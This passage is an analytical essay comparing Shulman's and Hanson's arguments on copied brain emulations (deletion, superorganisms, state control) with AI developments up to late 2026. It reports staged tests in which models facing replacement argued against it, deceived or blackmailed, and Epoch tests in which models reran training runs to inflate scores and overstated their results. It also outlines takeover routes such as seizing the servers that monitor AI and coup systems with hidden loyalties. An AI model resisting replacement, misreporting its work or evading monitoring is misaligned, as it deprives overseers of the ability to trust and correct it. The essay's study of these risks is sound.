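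Hanson's hope that governments would show restraint has some historical support. Miller reminded him that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. The United States did not launch one, although it was the only country with nuclear weapons until 1949. But its leaders would have faced a long and bloody war, whereas Shulman was asking what a government would do if it could disarm the others safely. For Hanson to be right, every government that gets this chance would have to hold back.

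### Ems that accept deletion

In 2008 Shulman presented revolt and control as alternatives that both threatened Hanson's scenario. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that competition would favour ems that do not need to be forced. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Such a group could work more cheaply. It could save an em at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks under an hour. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best student as the next template and delete the others. Ems that valued their own survival would object to both practices. The superorganism would then displace them as the Bobs displaced the Alices, so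 most ems might eventually belong to superorganisms.

Shulman thought that some people already had suitable beliefs. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the target faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. This is weak evidence about eviction, because a deleted em's place may go to a sibling copied earlier from the same original, and the survey did not ask about siblings. Shulman acknowledged this, and added that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

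An em that cares only about its own future might also help to create a superorganism. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, it will want each to care about the other, and it may accept training that has this effect.

These ems would remove the danger of revolt behind the first half of the 2008 dilemma but worsen the second half. A ruler could staff an army, police force and civil service with copies of one trusted mind, and replace the copies before their views changed. There might be one such officer for each of the other residents. Shulman noted that a state could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

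Superorganisms might also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would regard this as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace the dead copies on new hardware, so its members would consider the loss no worse than the deletion of copies on a normal working day.

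The paper also describes how superorganisms could form a singleton without any of them having a decisive lead. Two countries that distrust each other could sign a treaty limiting dangerous technology and send teams of inspectors, with emulation copies from each side, into both territories. Every inspector could raise the alarm, but only through short public messages that left little room for codes. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would erase whatever else they had learned, so neither country would have to fear spying. As more countries joined, the arrangement could become a world authority. However, whoever controls the hardware might feed the inspectors false information. Shulman proposed open-source software to protect them from tampering, but they would also have to trust the hardware it runs on.

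### Hanson's reply in 2011

In October 2011 Hanson replied to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that ems with shared values could coordinate better, but thought that sharing values would be expensive and that the benefits would run out long before a group became as large as the world. He observed that brains, teams and firms are fairly unified, while nations and species are much less so. Parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting those changes costs money.

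He also objected to the constant use of fresh copies. Ems that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be difficult to combine that knowledge in one mind. An employer that always returns to a single template would therefore innovate less. The template might also be good on average but worse at each job than an em that specialises in it.

Hanson thought that property and contracts could provide most of the gains. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. He conceded that this would favour people who accept such bargains peacefully, but thought they would need much less loyalty than a superorganism's members. Ems would already need property rights to protect them from other lineages, so applying the same rules among copies would add little burden.

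His argument about innovation gives good reason to doubt that one lineage would take over a whole economy. It matters less for guards and soldiers, whose employer may value predictability more than new ideas. A government could let its researchers learn for years and still replace its police every day. Hanson's distinction between accepting death and being devoted to a group is more damaging to the 2008 post. It breaks the link between the two halves of the dilemma, because a population that accepts death when it can no longer pay rent may still refuse to conquer anybody.

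He did not discuss the joint inspection teams. They would require only that each country could trust its own copies, not that the whole world share one set of values, so his point about scale does not rule them out.

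## How have the post's expectations aged?

"'Evicting' Brain Emulations" starts from Hanson's scenario and gives no date, so none of its expectations is overdue. Shulman also did not think ems were the most likely way for machines to take over human work. In an online discussion after Hanson's 2011 reply to the superorganisms paper, a reader objected that both men assumed emulation would matter. A commenter, evidently Shulman, answered that he did not presume emulation would come first "and indeed think that it probably won't". The paper was about what would follow if it did, and he thought some of its conclusions would also apply to other kinds of machine intelligence.

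As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a person. Instead, trained AI models do skilled work in large numbers of copies. Their use tests the economic part of Shulman's argument quite well, but it is a much poorer test of how copied people would react to deletion.

### Brain emulation

Researchers have made progress in mapping brains, but only small ones. Bradley and Saad (2025) recount in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that Google researchers and their collaborators mapped about 25,000 neurons and 20 million connections in the centre of a fruit fly's brain in 2020. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron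 microscopes about five years. Paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion.

Modellers also have to turn a wiring diagram into a working brain, and research on the fly gives a partly encouraging answer to the 2008 question of how much they can infer from shape alone. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, and only the wiring and the predicted chemical signals differ. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons a real fly needs to begin feeding. But this result covers only one circuit, and nobody has a model that behaves as a particular fly would in general.

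Simulations with far more neurons exist, but none copies a particular person's brain. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer model of a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which reproduced resting activity but ran about 600 times slower than real time. They also note that simulations of the nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, have only recently begun to reproduce some of its behaviour.

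The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is the most thorough survey since Sandberg and Bostrom's. In it, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They identify data as the bottleneck, rather than hardware or algorithms, because nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in an animal's brain. They consider faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most.

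Forecasts for human brain emulation have hardly moved. Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware estimates pointed to roughly the middle of the century. Sandberg's 2014 simulation, which repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain quantities, gave an even chance of emulation by 2059, assuming it ever arrives. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* now puts it "likely a few decades away", while Bradley and Saad allow that it may never be feasible. It is too early to tell whether the 2008 estimate was right.

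Hanson thought a decisive lead in emulation unlikely because he expected cheap computing to arrive last. At present, computing is ahead of brain data, which is closer to the case that worried him. His conclusion could still hold, because a scanning programme would be hard to hide. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so anybody scanning one with today's methods would need microscopes on an industrial scale, and rivals would notice. That argument would not apply if a cheap scanning method appeared suddenly.

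### Copied digital workers

Much of Shulman's account of templates describes trained AI models well. A developer spends heavily to train one model and then runs as many copies as its chips allow. Bradley and Saad observe that emulations and advanced AI systems both take vastly more computing to develop than to run, so their makers could profit by selling the systems' labour in bulk. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. The estimate is an upper bound and assumes the agents run on cheap models.

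Developers also train a model in a skill once, such as a new programming language, and every new copy has it, as Shulman expected of the trained emulations that would displace the Alices. Models also read and write much faster than people. Competition has pushed prices down, as Shulman expected, and Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Better chips and more efficient software also account for some of the fall, so it does not show that prices have reached the equivalent of a subsistence wage.

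An em would have the fears and attachments of the person scanned, but today's AI models are not copies of people. Their dispositions come from the text developers train them on and from later training that rewards some behaviour over other behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also stresses that modern AI architectures are fundamentally different from brains. Unlike Hanson's firms, AI developers don't have to take people as they are. They try to train the loyalties they want, and although they may not fully succeed, this makes Shulman's second possibility, of workers who submit reliably, more relevant than it would be for ems.

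### Replacement

Waves of replacement have arrived, with slightly more productive templates evicting older ones much as Shulman described. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were just behind them on 166. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the same publication. Customers move to the better model, and the developer eventually withdraws the old one and uses the chips for something else.

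Anthropic's promises about retired models resemble some of the arrangements Hanson imagined for ems. In November 2025 the company committed to keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it has released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interviewing each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to recording any preferences the model expresses about later models, without promising to act on them. Keeping the weights is closer to Hanson's cheap archive than to his slow-speed retirement, since a stored model does nothing unless someone runs it. The arrangement also depends on the survival of one company, as an em's pension would depend on its lender.

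In staged tests where researchers told models that a newer system would replace them, some models argued against it and some resorted to deception or blackmail. These models were trained on human writing, which includes many stories about people who fight for their lives, and nobody can yet tell how far their behaviour reflects a motive that would persist outside the test. The results therefore shouldn't be read as the revolt of the Alices. The lack of any revolt so far doesn't vindicate Hanson either, because his claim was about how people in poor societies accept death. But an owner's safety depends on what a model does, so a model that imitates those stories could be as dangerous as one that fears being replaced.

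Bradley and Saad raise a difficulty that neither man dwelt on. They imagine an em called Emma, whom a company in 2080 builds from thousands of brain scans and then makes safe by confining her, watching her and changing her goals. They argue that if a system like Emma has interests that matter morally, the usual methods of making AI safe are likely to wrong it deeply. They think the same is true of advanced AI models, and they recommend delaying both these and emulations until someone has resolved the ethical problems. Shulman thought control of copied minds was dangerous because of what the controller might do to everybody else, whereas Bradley and Saad think the control itself may wrong those minds.

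### Leads and state control

Hanson's guess that the leader would be about a year ahead at most has held up well for AI models. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The leading companies' scores on the index are even closer to one another. To illustrate what the spread of open-weight models means in practice, Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version.

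These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that companies have internal models stronger than their public ones and can run them on something like 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary customer can use. The leader is therefore further ahead of the public than the published scores show, though it might not be further ahead of its closest rival, which has unreleased models too.

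A six-month lead is not obviously short. Shulman's unanswered question to Hanson in 2008 also assumed a six-month lead. Whether that is enough depends on how much the leader can improve in that time, which depends on how fast AI can do research.

Shulman's expectation of nationalisation has fared worse. No government has taken over a leading AI developer. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the US companies have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to establish standards and best practices for safety. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so no state has a monopoly on those models.

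Shulman was thinking of machine workers far more disruptive to wages and to the military balance than AI has been so far, so nationalisation may still come. But many people have already downloaded models only months behind the best, and no government can take those back by seizing a company. A government could still seize the computers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In Shulman's growth model, that hardware lets a government turn a small technical lead into a large one.

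### Machines improving machines

According to the companion post, a leading project would use copied researchers to make its researchers better. Something of this kind has begun, though the people measuring it disagree about how much. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that makes it a useful assistant. Cotra and Denain analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

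AI research assistants may have caused the acceleration, but there is a more ordinary possible explanation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score much alike on this measure, which fits gw's account. If gw is right, a good part of the acceleration is catching up and will not continue at the same rate.

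The measure also has limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model can therefore become far better at research without its loss changing, and most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 seems to have been of this kind.

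METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

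Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would rather keep, dismissing all its human researchers, than employ the world's best humans without AI. A company with such AI would be close to the position of the leader in Shulman's companion post. A speedup of 1.7 times is far short of that and is consistent with people still directing the work.

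Epoch AI tested whether AI could do AI research without human researchers. It gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*), and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance. Newer models did better but still didn't match the human method, though they had probably read the paper on it during training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents did the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

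Both of Epoch's models also overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they recognised this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either would be a serious problem for Shulman's leader, because his growth model counts a researcher-year as progress whether or not anyone can trust the findings. If people have to check everything, their time limits the pace of research, and adding more copies helps much less.

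These results may not last, since Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and both developers have since released stronger models. As of late 2026, the evidence supports Shulman's expectation that machine researchers would speed up the project that owns them, but nobody has yet seen the runaway improvement that would turn a lead of a few months into control of everything else.

### Who takes over?

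Shulman's later statements concern trained AI much more than ems. In 2023 interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the same feedback loop as in the companion post, with AI systems in place of copied engineers. He also explained how such systems might take power from humans, beginning with control of the servers that run and monitor them. In this account, having goals that differ from their owners' and being able to win is enough for them to take power, even if nobody evicts them first.

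Hanson remained unconvinced. In 2014 he reviewed the case for a sudden takeover in "I Still Don't Get Foom". In a 2023 essay for *Quillette*, "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?", he argued against a pause in AI development. He thought the scenario his critics feared required too many unlikely things at once, since an AI would have to improve enormously without its owners noticing and also acquire goals that set it against them. He expected law and competition to restrain AIs, as they restrain people and firms.

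Hanson's objection has some force against an AI that acts alone, but little against an owner who notices the improvement and wants to use it. Shulman discussed this danger in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours about how a country could prevent coups once its army and police depend on AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) also addresses it. Even a dictator now needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. Forethought argues that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project might also build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later act for somebody else. Or a few people might keep exclusive control of AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

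Unlike the conquest Shulman described in 2008, a coup doesn't require a lead over foreign rivals. The plotters only have to overcome their own country's institutions, and a lead of a few months over the rest of the government might be enough for that.

It is less clear whether the rapid spread of AI makes such plots harder. Other groups with similar models could resist, and nobody would have the best weapons to themselves for long. But the forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as skills like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reach competitors and then open models, disrupting a country at a critical moment will take fewer people. Forethought's remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup and having independent experts inspect it for hidden loyalties, which its builders would have trained it to conceal.
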